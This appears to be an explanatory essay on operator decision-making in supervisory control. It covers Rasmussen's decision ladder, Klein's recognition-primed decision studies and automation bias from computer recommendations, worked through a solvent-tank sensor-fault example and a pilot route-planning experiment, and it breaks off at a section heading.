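# When operators of computer-assisted systems need to assess a situation fully for themselves

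## The full decision sequence and what an independent assessment adds

Supervisory control means overseeing a process that a computer runs. Automatic controllers keep the temperatures, flows or flight path where they should be. A person starts the process, watches it, adjusts it occasionally, and steps in when something departs from the plan. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, named power plants and modern aircraft as examples. They considered the key feature to be the intelligent computer between the person and the process.

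The operator is the person responsible for supervising the process and acting on it, such as a control-room engineer, an air traffic controller, a pilot or a clinician. In *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) observed that operators in an automated industrial plant depend on the displays because they do little or nothing by hand and so cannot rely on a hands-on feel for the process. The paper describes the work as a joint effort between designers and operators. Designers make many of the decisions years ahead and build them into the automatic system and the training, but they cannot foresee every disturbance. When an unforeseen one occurs, the operator in effect finishes the design for that occasion.

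Operators often have a decision aid to help with the disturbance as well. This is a computer system, with or without AI, that diagnoses, warns or recommends while a person keeps the decision. The usual way to analyse how much of the decision that person still has to work through comes from Jens Rasmussen, who worked at Risø, the Danish atomic energy laboratory. According to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), he had earlier designed a control room for a Danish reactor and studied how technicians traced faults in electronic circuits. He modelled the operator as a component of the system, but Technology's Stories' *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations* reports that he wanted operators to feel like responsible decision-makers rather than cogs.

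### The decision ladder

Rasmussen and his colleagues recorded operators talking through their work while they started up power stations. The operators said little about how they reasoned. They mostly named what they knew at a given moment: the state of the plant, the next task, the action under way. In *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, Rasmussen (1976) arranged these "states of knowledge" in the order in which a novice would have to reach them and drew them as a ladder with two legs. The left leg goes up through analysis of the situation to the choice of a goal, and the right leg goes down through planning to the action. Each activity turns one state of knowledge into the next.

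| Activity | Question | State of knowledge that results |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Is there a need to act? | Alert |
| Observation | What is going on? | A set of observations |
| Identification | What lies behind it? | The state of the system |
| Interpretation | What will the effect be? | Ambiguity: competing consequences and aims |
| Evaluation | Which goal comes first? | The chosen goal |
| Interpretation, on the way down | What state would meet that goal? | The target state |
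| Task definition | What has to change in the plant? | The task |
| Planning | How is it to be done? | The procedure |
| Execution | | The action itself |

A full assessment means working through all of these steps, and a constructed example shows what each involves. A tank 4 metres tall, with a floor area of 10 square metres, feeds a pump. Solvent enters at 30 cubic metres an hour and the pump draws it out at the same rate, so the level stays at 2 metres. Then, over half an hour, the displayed level climbs to 3.5 metres. A high-level alarm sounds, and a decision aid that uses only the level sensor recommends stopping the inflow. The cause is nearly always excess inflow, and the advice is right. Very rarely, the sensor has failed and reads 3.5 metres when the level is still 2. If the operator stops the inflow then, the pump empties the tank's 20 cubic metres in 40 minutes and runs dry.

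**Activation.** Here the alarm starts the process, but an experienced operator's sense of how the plant is running may prompt a check before any alarm. Rasmussen (1974) noted in *The human data processor as a system component* that in a highly automated plant this sense can easily stop matching what is happening, and then a warning signal usually comes first. At this point the operator knows only that something needs attention.

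During **observation**, the operator has to choose which instruments to read, because nobody can read them all. In the tank case, an operator who looks widely checks the level trend, the inflow and outflow meters and the maintenance log. Both meters read 30 cubic metres an hour, and the log shows that a technician worked on the level sensor the day before.

**Identification.** The operator now has to say what state of the plant would produce these readings. Rasmussen listed several ways of doing it: comparing the readings with patterns learned earlier, tracing the disturbance through the layout of the plant, reasoning from cause to effect, or guessing and testing the guess. For the tank, cause and effect will do. The level can rise only as fast as liquid accumulates, so

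$$A\,\frac{dh}{dt} = Q_{in} - Q_{out}$$

where *A* is the floor area, *h* the level and the two *Q*s the flows. A rise of 1.5 metres in half an hour is 3 metres an hour, which over 10 square metres makes a surplus of 30 cubic metres an hour. The inflow meter ought to read 60. It reads 30. So either the level sensor is wrong or a flow meter is, and the log points to the sensor.

In *A Model of Human Decision Making in Complex Systems*, Rasmussen and Lind (1982) considered identification the most frequently critical step. They also saw that it is easier because operators need to know only how the plant deviates from a normal, specified or forbidden state, not its absolute state. Rasmussen had made a related point in 1974, that an operator can often restore an upset balance without knowing what upset it. If a plant is overheating, reducing the power input will help whatever the cause. This approach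 is sensible in practice, but it fails in the tank because the balance there was never upset, so the operator has to establish that there is a deviation before correcting it.

**Interpretation** means working out what would follow if each explanation of the situation were true. If the tank really stands at 3.5 metres and is filling at the rate the display implies, it has room for another 5 cubic metres and will overflow in 10 minutes. If the sensor is faulty, no spill is coming, and the danger comes from the action taken to prevent one.

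### Choosing the goal

At the top of the ladder, the operator decides what matters most. Rasmussen aptly calls the state of knowledge that leads into this step "ambiguity". More than one hypothesis may remain after identification, and each has consequences for the plant's efficiency, the risk of damage and other work in progress. These considerations often call for different plant states. No instrument displays how much cost the organisation would accept to avoid a given risk, so operators have to ask what it expects of them.

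For the tank, the operator must balance preventing a spill, protecting the pump, and maintaining the supply to whatever the pump feeds. If the tank held clean water, a small overflow would do little harm, and the operator might reasonably leave the valve alone while somebody went to look. With solvent, a spill is the worst outcome, so even a modest chance that the level reading is right justifies stopping the inflow at once, provided that somebody establishes the true level well before the pump runs dry. The evidence about the sensor is the same in both cases, but the action differs because the goals are ranked differently.

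Rasmussen and Goodstein gave a general order of decisions for emergencies that starts from the same place. Operators first consider the overall consequences for safety and production, and whether the plant should go to a safer state such as standby or shutdown. They then consider whether other equipment or functions can take over. They look for the root cause last, although engineers tend to be curious about the broken part first.

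This is also the step that operators most often skip. Rasmussen held that a trained operator has to reach it "only in very unique situations", but warned in the same passage that bypassing it can be crucial when the situation is critical. One reason operators skip it so easily is that a rule such as "high level: cut the inflow" already contains a goal. Whoever wrote the rule ranked preventing overflow above everything else, and an operator who applies it adopts that ranking without considering it. Rasmussen and Goodstein described similar emergency procedures in large plants, where the operators make the diagnosis but take their priorities and plan of action from material the designer prepared. This is efficient, and it is safe as long as the designer's ranking suits the plant's current condition. A plant with its spare pump out for repair may need a different ranking. Sheridan and Hennessy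 concluded more generally that nobody can fully close a supervisory control system, since the human supervisor must remain able to set subgoals.

### Down the other side

Once the goal is fixed, the operator plans how to reach it. The target state is a true tank level of about 2 metres with inflow and outflow equal, though the operator will accept a limited period without inflow in the meantime. The task is therefore to stop the inflow for now, find out the real level, and then restore the flow or lower the level. The procedure is to close the inflow valve and note the time, send a colleague to read the sight glass on the tank, and stop the pump if no reading has come after 20 minutes. Rasmussen thought it important at this stage whether the operator could undo a mistake. In this case, the operator can reopen a closed valve but may not be able to undo damage to the pump.

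The operator then carries out the action and checks whether it had the expected effect, as operators in the power-station recordings often did. Ten minutes after the valve closes, the colleague reads a level of 1.5 metres. Losing 5 cubic metres would bring the tank to that level if it had started at 2 metres, but only to 3 metres if it had started at 3.5. The operator reopens the valve and marks the sensor as faulty.

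The first movement of the valve was the one the computer recommended. The assessment kept that advice and added a time limit and a reading from a different instrument, and these additions saved the pump.

The diagram simplifies how operators actually think. Rasmussen himself called it very idealised, because the activities overlap and people jump back and forth between them. Naikar (2010), in *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model*, treats it as a template of what needs doing, whoever does it and however they do it. This makes it useful for describing decision aids, because one can mark which steps the computer has taken over. For example, a bare recommendation to cut the inflow covers every step from observation to the task, so the operator only has to close a valve.

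### Skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behaviour

Experienced operators skip large parts of the ladder by using shortcuts, which are learned links from an early step to a later one. Rasmussen distinguished two kinds. In one, the operator may perceive a late state of knowledge directly, seeing "ready for the next stage" on a panel where a novice sees twelve dials. In the other, one state of knowledge brings up another by association, as when knowing the state of the plant immediately suggests the task. When starting up a power-plant boiler, operators commonly observed the plant state, named the task and ran through a practised sequence of actions.

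Rasmussen's better-known classification sorts behaviour by what controls it, and Rasmussen and Lind set it out beside the ladder. Skill-based behaviour is practised, automatic movement without much conscious control, such as easing a valve to hold a needle steady. In Naikar's mapping, it runs across the bottom of the ladder from activation to execution. In rule-based behaviour, the operator recognises a situation and applies a stored if-then rule, learned from experience or instructions; these are the shortcuts across the middle. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The operator reasons from a mental model of how the system works and makes a plan for that situation, which means going all the way up one leg of the ladder and down the other.

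The name "knowledge-based" can mislead, because it refers only to reasoning from a model of the system, and an expert's rules may also hold a great deal of knowledge. People also don't choose one of these kinds of behavior over the others. Rules set skilled movements in motion. In an example from Rasmussen and Lind, a single decision to go home for dinner may be enough to get a driver all the way there if nothing disturbs the trip.

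The biggest change between rules and reasoning is in how the operator uses a reading. In the same paper's terms, an operator in rule-based behaviour treats information as a *sign*, a label that calls up an action, and in knowledge-based behaviour as a *symbol*, something to reason with. As a sign, 3.5 metres means "cut the inflow". The same reading as a symbol means 35 cubic metres of solvent, a quantity that has to agree with the flow meters and in this case does not.

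Rasmussen proposed that people switch to conscious reasoning at a given step only if they recognise some uncertainty in the information they already have. Otherwise they accept the state as given, or leap. An alarm and a recommendation that agree give operators very little reason to feel uncertain, even though in the tank example both come from one sensor and so are a single piece of evidence.

### Three depths of checking

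An operator who receives a recommendation can accept it without further assessment. In the tank example, that means closing the valve when the computer recommends it and turning to something else. This usually works, but in rare cases the pump runs dry while the display still shows a nearly full tank.

A plausibility check goes a little deeper, because the operator treats the recommendation as a hypothesis and asks whether it makes sense. The display shows a high level, 3.5 metres, and less inflow would bring it down, so the advice passes, but the pump still runs dry. Rasmussen saw the same habit in skilled operators well before computers gave much advice. They hardly read the instruments and instead checked the panel for answers to yes/no questions, to confirm what they already believed. He thought this was very efficient but made attention so selective that operators were no longer open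 to the unexpected. One way operators fail, according to him, is by testing an intuitive guess against the wrong subset of the information.

Plausibility checks can still be useful. A single question, whether the inflow meter read above normal, would have taken the operator a few seconds and exposed the fault. A quick check is useful to the extent that its answer would be different if the advice were wrong. But finding such a question requires some idea of how the advice might be wrong, and someone who starts from the recommendation has little reason to look for one.

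In an independent assessment, the operator works through the case from the evidence, without starting from the computer's conclusion. This requires more than a full assessment does. An operator might accept "excess inflow" from the computer and then carefully weigh consequences, rank goals and plan the response, all based on a wrong identification. Independence matters most on the left leg of the ladder, where the operator decides what is going on.

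An independent assessment adds evidence, because operators know things that the computer may have no access to. Rasmussen and Goodstein mentioned ongoing maintenance work and accumulated operating experience in particular, and the log entry about the level sensor is an example of such knowledge. The assessment also adds a second way to reach the answer, which won't necessarily go wrong in the same place as the first, and it returns the choice of goal to someone who knows the current circumstances.

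An independent assessment can still be wrong, though. Conscious reasoning is slow, and Rasmussen pointed out that the limits of short-term memory push people to consider only part of the relevant data, especially under stress. An operator who wrongly distrusts the level sensor has 10 minutes before solvent reaches the floor. Independence also depends on having other sources of data. If the plant had no flow meters, sight glass or log, the operator would be reasoning from the same faulty sensor as the computer, and even a careful assessment would not be independent in any useful sense.

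### The claim of 1987

Rasmussen and Goodstein thought that in the real world, going through the whole rational decision sequence was "probably mostly restricted to novices feeling their way". Experienced people, they wrote, use a large stock of "if this, then that" association rules to get from a familiar-looking situation to a response without the analysis in between.

The evidence for the part about experienced people is reasonably good. In the power-station recordings, operators mentioned very little planning and went into detail mainly when something unfamiliar happened. People may reason without saying so, which limits what recordings of speech can show. Rasmussen considered that possibility but found it more reasonable to suppose that the operators were using processes they could not put into words. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues reached a similar result through more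 than 150 interviews with fireground commanders, tank platoon leaders, design engineers and other experienced decision-makers. Naikar reports that they found very few decisions came from comparing options. Mostly, these people recognised the kind of situation they were in and knew a typical response.

The claim about novices has less support than it appears to have. Rasmussen assumed that the ladder's steps were those a novice must take, and then described skilled work as departures from them. He did not derive the steps from observing beginners. The recordings were of trained operators, so they could not test whether real novices reason in this orderly way rather than guess or copy a colleague.

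"Mostly" also allows for an exception that Rasmussen had identified in 1974, when he wrote that a trained operator who meets a unique plant state has to interpret its consequences just as a novice would. In 1987 he and Goodstein went further and argued that displays and controls should be designed to push experienced operators towards the longer route more often, because no stock of quick responses covers every situation.

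## Why experienced operators skip steps in routine work

Experienced operators acquire their quick responses over years of ordinary work, most of which goes well. A response that worked last time comes to mind sooner the next time, and after enough repetitions, recognizing the situation is enough to prompt it. Operators could hardly keep up without these quick responses. If 15 alarms came in an hour, fully assessing them at five minutes each would take 75 minutes. In the power-station recordings, Rasmussen found that operators had several tasks under way at the same time. He thought that skipping the conscious reasoning considerably increased how much they could handle.

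### How a shortcut forms

Suppose the level in the solvent tank is high for the usual reason: too much liquid is actually flowing in. The first time a new operator sees this, the operator compares the flows, works out when the tank will overflow, considers what a spill would do and decides to close the inflow valve. The level falls. The second time, the operator remembers most of the answer. By the twentieth, the operator sees a high level and closes the inflow valve without going through any of the reasoning.

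Experienced operators skip the steps in between for different reasons. They skip choosing a goal because the choice hardly ever changes. For example, preventing a spill mattered more than keeping the flow uninterrupted last week, and it still does, so they don't question the ranking built into the rule.

Experienced operators skip comparing options in routine work because one response usually works. Thinking of a second takes effort, and it would nearly always be worse. With only one option and one goal, predicting consequences adds little, so operators skip that step too. Planning is reduced to a practised sequence of movements.

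Experienced operators still observe the system during routine work, but more narrowly. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) collects research on how people decide in real working conditions. Rasmussen, who contributed a chapter, expected people to use only as many cues as they need to choose between the actions they have in mind. If an operator always either cuts the inflow or leaves it alone, the level reading is enough to decide. The flow meters would help identify a faulty sensor, but an operator who isn't considering that possibility has no reason to look at them.

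Laboratory research on physicians, stockbrokers and other professionals seems to fit this. Experts named up to 10 cues as relevant to a diagnosis, yet two or three were usually enough to account for their judgements. Rasmussen was wary of this evidence because the experimenters gave people a written description and asked for a label. At work, people look for information themselves in order to choose an action.

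Rasmussen thought that operators learn most of their working rules by trying things and keeping what succeeds, or from a colleague or an instruction, so an operator who takes a shortcut may have no original analysis to reconstruct if asked. The psychologist John Anderson had described practice roughly as "compiling" knowledge about a system into procedures, which Rasmussen considered possible but not typical. Rasmussen also argued that reasoning doesn't itself turn into a skill. The automatic routine develops separately while the operator uses reasoning to supervise it, and the reasoning then deteriorates from lack of use. During this transition, a half-formed routine and half-forgotten rules may interfere with each other and cause errors.

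Two operators may both cut the inflow at 3.5 metres, although one worked out the reason years ago and the other copied the previous shift. Their routine work would not show the difference. Operators also keep a rule because it works in the cases they meet, so rare exceptions have little influence on it.

### What makes one way of thinking preferable to another

Operators normally have several procedures for the same task. Rasmussen wrote in 1974 that their choice depends on the working conditions, their training and experience, how they understand the task and what they are trying to do well. His best evidence for this came from electronics technicians, whom he and his colleague Jensen recorded thinking aloud as they traced faults in a maintenance workshop. They studied technicians because serious faults in power stations are too rare to yield many recordings of people reasoning about them.

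The researchers analysed 40 of these recordings in detail. They broke each one into elementary mental operations, coded these for a computer, and then searched the printouts by eye for recurring sequences. *Notes on human performance analysis* (Hollnagel, Pedersen and Rasmussen, 1981) describes the method.

Under normal workshop conditions, the technicians mostly used general search routines. They followed the usual signal path through the equipment, measured at a convenient point, judged that one reading good or bad, and moved on to the next. They needed only a rough map of the circuit and made little attempt to combine the readings. When taking a measurement was unpleasant or risky, they instead considered carefully what they already knew in relation to how that particular circuit was built and how it worked.

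A constructed example shows why it can make sense either to check parts in order or to think about where to measure next. Suppose a signal passes through 16 stages, one of which is faulty. Checking the stages in order takes eight or nine measurements on average. Choosing each measurement to rule out half of the remaining stages takes only four, but suppose each choice takes a minute of thought. If a measurement takes 10 seconds, checking in order takes about a minute and a half, and the halving method takes nearly five minutes. If a measurement takes 10 minutes, because the equipment is live and somebody has to approve it, checking in order takes about 85 minutes and the halving method takes 44.

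Researchers who studied US Navy technicians in the 1960s found that they were inconsistent and unsystematic and took many measurements whose results they could have deduced. The researchers compared them with an ideal troubleshooter who chooses each observation based on everything learned so far. In a 1993 chapter in a book edited by Klein and colleagues, Rasmussen objected that this standard minimises the number of observations, even though observations take almost no effort in a workshop. Customers reward a quick repair and don't see how elegant the reasoning was.

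In the chapter he wrote that strategies differ in how efficiently they use observations and in how much mental strain, time, and knowledge of the failed equipment they require. The load on memory, which he elsewhere treated as a main limit on conscious reasoning, and the consequences of a mistake matter in the same way. His experts often misjudged a reading, which he was willing to regard as a tradeoff for speed. He compared them to expert mathematicians, who reportedly make more errors than students but notice and correct them much more effectively.

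| Criterion | Quick checks in a familiar order | Reasoning from how the system works |
|---|---|---|
| Mental strain | Low, since each reading is simply good or bad | High |
| Memory load | Little to carry from one check to the next | Earlier findings have to stay in mind |
| Time | Short, if measuring is quick | Long, because of the thought before each measurement |
| Cost of observation | Bearable only if measurements are cheap and safe | Lower, because fewer measurements are needed |
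| Cost of mistakes | Acceptable if later checks will expose an error | Worth the effort if an error would do damage first |

The workshop fits the middle column in every row, but a control room often doesn't, because an operator's mistake may change the plant before any later reading shows it.

Rasmussen's two accounts of these technicians don't quite agree. In the 1976 paper, he reported a "pronounced fixation" on familiar routines, which the technicians kept using even when some careful thought about the information they already had would have led to the fault faster. He doubted that they consciously decided on a procedure at all, and described them as linking familiar routines along the path of least resistance. In 1993, he judged them "very rational in their choice of procedures". Both accounts can be true. A habit can work very well over hundreds of repairs and still be the wrong choice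 for a particular one, and a person who chooses by habit won't notice when it is. The evidence is fairly narrow, since it comes from what people said aloud while repairing electronics, a job in which they could usually stop and measure again.

### When a full assessment is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when skipping is sensible. Let *p* be the chance that the familiar reading of the situation is wrong, *d* the chance that a full assessment would catch the error, *L* the loss that catching it would avert, and *c* the cost of the assessment. On average the assessment saves *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

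$$p \times d \times L > c$$

For the tank, suppose that an assessment takes 40 euros' worth of staff time and catches 80% of wrong readings, and that a ruined pump and the lost production cost 10,000 euros. The assessment is then worth its cost when *p* is above 40 / (0.8 × 10,000) = 0.005, or one case in 200.

If the level sensor is at fault in only one of 1,000 high-level alarms, assessing all 1,000 costs 40,000 euros and saves 8,000 on average, so operators are right to skip the assessment. But if a technician worked on the sensor yesterday, and one sensor in 20 reads wrongly after such work, *p* is 5%, even though the alarm looks the same. An assessment that costs 40 euros then saves 400 on average.

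Operators can also make a partial check. Suppose that looking at the inflow meter costs 2 euros and exposes 60% of wrong readings. This is worthwhile whenever *p* is above about 0.03%, or one case in 3,000, so it is worth doing even for routine alarms. Continuing to the full assessment costs another 38 euros and raises the share of wrong readings caught from 60% to 80%. The extra step is worthwhile only when *p* is above 1.9%, nearly four times the original threshold. An effective, cheap check therefore makes the full assessment harder to justify in ordinary cases, at least on cost alone.

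The model leaves out several things. An assessment can also lead an operator to reject a correct reading. If this happens in 1% of the cases where the reading is right and costs 2,000 euros each time, the threshold rises from 0.5% to about 0.75%. Under time pressure, *c* includes whatever happens to the plant while the operator is thinking, and the other alarms that go unanswered. The model also treats *d* as fixed, although it surely depends on how recently the operator last practised. Finally, the person who puts in the 40 euros' worth of effort seldom bears the loss.

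By far the biggest omission is that the operator doesn't know *p*, the probability that the familiar reading is wrong. Experience is a poor guide to it near the threshold at which a full assessment becomes worthwhile. If *p* is 1%, twice that threshold, an operator still has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in 100 cases. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 0.5%, the operator would need about 600 consecutive cases without an error. If the possible loss were 10 million euros instead of 10,000, the threshold would fall to one case in 200,000, and nobody could learn from personal experience whether *p* is above or below it.

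These calculations also assume that the operator learns of every error, which is optimistic. An operator who briefly cuts the inflow because of a false reading, sees nothing go wrong and reopens the valve will probably remember it as another success. The operator also needs *p* for the current case, but experience gives at best an average over all the cases that looked like it.

Nothing in Rasmussen's work on technicians suggests that people do this arithmetic in any form. The model is more useful for judging whether a habit is worth having in a given workplace, and for noticing when a change means operators should suspend it.

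### Evidence from the fireground

Klein and his colleagues began with commanders of city fire crews, who couldn't put a problem aside for an hour as a technician usually can with a faulty instrument. They interviewed the commanders about recent emergencies, asking which options had existed, which they had considered, what cues had mattered and how their goals had shifted. Klein reported, in his chapter of a book with colleagues, that the commanders rejected the researchers' vocabulary, saying they weren't making choices, considering alternatives or assessing probabilities. They could name other courses of action afterwards, but insisted that they hadn't thought about them at the time.

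Klein developed the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In its simplest form, a commander recognises the type of situation and carries out the typical response. If there is time, the commander first imagines carrying it out in this particular place, to see what might go wrong. If the response would run into trouble, the commander modifies it, or drops it and considers the next most typical one. The commander looks for the first option that will work rather than the best one.

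One team fighting a forest fire, for example, planned to move crews along a road until somebody pointed out that a slight change of wind would bring the fire across it. They closed the road and used a less convenient one without comparing the merits of the two.

Klein found that commanders could rarely recall a specific earlier fire and reason from it, though he had expected them to. Years of separate incidents had merged into a general sense of what is typical. This fits Rasmussen's account of how shortcuts form, and it means an experienced person may be unable to say which past cases a response is based on.

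In five studies, Klein's group then identified the decisions people had made during non-routine events or difficult tasks, and counted how many they had made by recognition and how many by comparing options.

| People studied | Decision points | Handled by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, first study | 156 | 80% |
| City fire commanders, second study, experts | 48 | 58% |
| City fire commanders, second study, novices | 33 | 46% |
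| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The 80% in the first row includes trivial decisions, while the second study of city commanders counted only non-routine ones. The wildfire commanders, who averaged 24 years of experience, relied on recognition for 56% of their decisions about fighting the fire but only 39% of those about organisation, such as whether to relieve someone of command. The design engineers relied on it for 60% of their difficult decisions despite being under no time pressure, so haste can't fully explain its use.

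These figures support a more modest claim than the one usually made for the model. Naikar's summary, that very few decisions came from comparing options, overstates them. In every group except the first, at least 40% of the decision points showed some sign of a comparison. The coding rule explains part of this, because the researchers classified a decision as analytical if there was any indication that the person had contrasted two options, even briefly. Independent coders agreed 87% to 94% of the time. But the rule covered only comparisons that people reported, so it would have missed any that a commander forgot or was never aware of making.

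Klein acknowledged that he couldn't rule out unconscious comparison, but argued that those who believed in it had to prove it. He added that people probably can't make an analytical comparison in under a minute. This argument is reasonable when applied to a commander outside a burning building, but it doesn't help much with the engineers.

The comparison between experts and novices is weaker still. The figures are about 28 of 48 decision points for experts and 15 of 33 for novices, and chance alone could easily produce that gap. The tank platoon leaders, who were in their first 10 days of training, had the lowest share of all. This fits the same pattern, but they were also doing a different job.

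The studies offer only indirect evidence about routine work, because the researchers chose unusual events. People presumably rely on recognition more often on quiet days, as the higher figure in the study that counted trivial decisions suggests. It is also unclear how closely a control room resembles a fireground. Klein found that people tend to analyse when the data are abstract and numerical, when the problem has many interacting parts, when different groups disagree, and when they will have to justify what they did. Many of these conditions are present in a control room. Yet Rasmussen's operators, who worked with instruments all day, seldom mentioned a numerical reading, so experienced operators may learn to recognise a situation from numbers almost as a fire commander does from smoke.

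### Whether experts really skip the assessment

On Klein's account, experienced people still assess the situation but skip comparing options. When they recognise a situation, they also recognise which goals they can reasonably pursue, which cues to watch, what to expect next, and what action is typical.

One commander arrived at a four-storey apartment building and found a fire in the laundry chute, at basement level. He saw no smoke from the front, so he judged that the fire had just started and sent crews to the first and second floors to put it out from above. He expected them to get above the fire in time, but they reported that it had already passed them. He walked back to the front of the building, saw smoke coming from under the eaves, and concluded that the fire had spread along the top floor. He stopped the attack, called for a second unit and ordered a search for people trapped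 inside. The crews got everyone out, but the building burned.

The commander went through most of the left leg of the ladder. He identified the state of the building twice, the second time because his expectation had failed. Expectations can protect an operator in the same way, but only if the operator gets the evidence against them. A fire commander notices smoke and shouting without looking for them, whereas an operator who expects a high inflow has to check the inflow meter to find out that it isn't high.

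Naikar traced the variations of Klein's model on the decision ladder to see whether the two were compatible. In the simplest variation, the person goes straight from observation to recognizing the state of the system, which brings a workable action to mind, and then carries out that action. If the situation doesn't clearly match a known type, the person makes more observations before identifying it. If the action needs checking, the person imagines the resources and sequence it requires, which is work on the ladder's right leg. The ladder can accommodate all of these routes, but none of them includes going to the top to rank competing goals.

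The ladder doesn't show how a person gets from one state of knowledge to the next. It has no separate place for matching a pattern, building a story to explain an oddity or simulating an action in the mind. Naikar explains that a separate analysis covers these. The same shortcut arrow on the ladder can therefore represent an operator who correctly grasped the state of the plant at a glance, with clear expectations, or one who responded to a single familiar cue without identifying anything.

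Whether a step counts as skipped also depends on whether one looks at the whole task or only part of it. Hollnagel and colleagues noted that skilled work is hierarchical, and that highly professional people make deliberate decisions only at a high level and leave the rest to routine. For example, a technician may properly diagnose that a unit has failed and then replace it without first identifying the internal state of the equipment. The repair as a whole includes an identification, even though the replacement does not.

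Operators have the best case for skipping the weighing of goals, but one of Klein's own examples shows the harm this can do. In 1973 an Israeli general had to decide how to respond to a Libyan airliner that had strayed over the Sinai, appeared to prepare for landing and then turned away to the west. He tried to imagine how a legitimate pilot could have done this in good faith and couldn't. He concluded that the flight was not legitimate, and after that the goal of stopping its escape seemed obvious. The aircraft was a civilian flight that had lost its way, and more than 100 people died when Israeli fighters forced it down. Klein wrote that even in retrospect it is hard to specify a better strategy. One strategy based on the ladder is to ask, before acting on the most plausible story, what would happen if it were wrongly accepted and what would happen if it were wrongly rejected. The general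 assessed the situation at some length, but by Klein's account he let his conclusion about the flight determine the goal.

Operators sometimes appear to skip assessment because they did it earlier. In his chapter for Klein and colleagues, Rasmussen described research on fighter pilots who rehearsed the predictable turns of a mission before take-off so that they could respond automatically during it. They had analysed the options on the ground, where it was easier to think. This preparation works for the situations they foresaw.

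Other people may also do part of the assessment. In a hospital that Rasmussen's group observed, doctors and nurses planned operations in conferences without listing the alternatives. Each person knew something different about the patient and spoke up if a proposal conflicted with it. The discussion continued until the surgeon in charge could settle on a plan that nobody had reason to dispute. An operator who skips the same step while working alone has nobody to point out such conflicts.

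## How a computer recommendation makes it easier to skip the assessment

Most decision aids give an operator who works alone an answer, but they don't raise objections as a colleague could. Having that answer gives the operator one more way to skip steps in the assessment.

Even a hasty shortcut of the operator's own includes some idea of the tank's state, which gives the operator expectations that a later reading can contradict. A computer's recommendation to stop the inflow enters the ladder much later, at the task. The operator can carry it out without forming any belief about the tank's state, and would then have no expectations for a later reading to contradict.

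An operator's own shortcuts also cover only familiar situations. In an unfamiliar one, no response comes to mind and the operator hesitates. A decision aid may offer a response as quickly in an unfamiliar case as in a familiar one, even to someone on the first day of the job.

Automation bias means relying on a decision aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, and as a result following its wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem it fails to flag (an error of omission). Stopping the inflow because of a faulty sensor is an error of commission. If the sensor had instead stuck at 2 metres while the tank filled, no alarm would have sounded, and an operator who was waiting for one would have made an error of omission. The experiments below mostly measure errors of commission, which are easy to count because the experimenter can supply a wrong answer and see who accepts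 it. These counts don't show whether participants accepted the answer instead of looking for evidence themselves, which is what would make it automation bias.

### Three ways a suggestion displaces evidence

The simplest possibility is that people look at less of the raw data when they have a recommendation. An operator advised to close a valve, for example, may do so without looking at the inflow meter, because they already have an answer to the question the reading would have helped settle. A record of which displays the operator opened would show whether this happened.

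An operator who looks at everything can still end up too close to the suggested answer, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose an operator reasoning from the flow meters alone would put the true level at 2 metres. The aid says 3.5, and the operator settles on 2.6. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a standard way to express this pull as a weight *w*:

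$$F = (1-w)\,I + w\,A$$

Here *I* is the person's independent estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final judgement. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The tank operator moved their estimate 0.6 metres out of a possible 1.5, so *w* is 0.4.

The suggestion can also change how an operator interprets evidence. The log entry about yesterday's work on the level sensor gives an operator with no opinion yet a reason to doubt the reading. An operator who already believes the tank is filling may find the entry reassuring, since a freshly serviced sensor ought to be accurate, and become more confident in the wrong answer after checking the log. Opening more displays would help an operator who hadn't looked, but it may do little for one who reads each new item as confirmation.

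### A route already on the screen

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports an experiment in which 30 airline pilots used a computer system to change an aircraft's route when bad weather lay ahead. All 30 had the same weather displays and worked through the same four cases. Ten could only sketch routes, leg by leg, while the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also showed them a suggested route at the start of each case.

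In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way and all the pilots went round it to the north. In each of the two groups given computer-generated routes, nine of the ten pilots took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes, only two chose that one, and six stayed further away. The sketching pilots had to zoom in on a point beside the storm to draw the next leg, and there they began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the complete route on a national map and judged that it was fine. Four of the sketching pilots also worked out a southern route in detail, which none of the other 20 did.

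Both northern routes were sound, so this result is about what the pilots considered, not whether they chose well. The researchers admitted they hadn't predicted it, because they had overlooked the uncertainty in that forecast themselves.

In the second case, the suggestion helped, and the pilots who looked at too little data were the ones working without it. A southern route looked attractive on the radar but had headwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots took it, which added about 3% to their fuel use and eight minutes to the flight. Three of the ten never opened the wind display. Of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer, 19 went north.

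In the third case, the computer suggested a poor route. It treated forecasts as certain, and its default settings produced an eastern route between two severe storms that might merge. One of the pilots who sketched their own routes chose this one, as did three of those who could request suggestions and four of those who saw it at the start.

At least three of those four pilots looked beyond the suggested route, since nine of the ten in their group worked out more than one general direction in detail, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those who could request routes. All 30 pilots looked at the radar. Several who saw the suggestion first produced the better western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then returned to the eastern route without considering how reliable the forecast around it was. One of them said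 afterwards that he would have preferred to go west.

This looks more like uneven testing than a failure to look, since the alternative had to pass a test that the suggestion did not. Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance" was too shallow a label for it, and noted that one sketching pilot reached the same poor route unaided by choosing each leg without considering the whole route.

The experiment is good evidence that a suggestion changes what experienced people consider, but weaker evidence that it leads them into danger. With ten pilots in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of four against one or wider about 30% of the time.

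### How far advice moves an estimate

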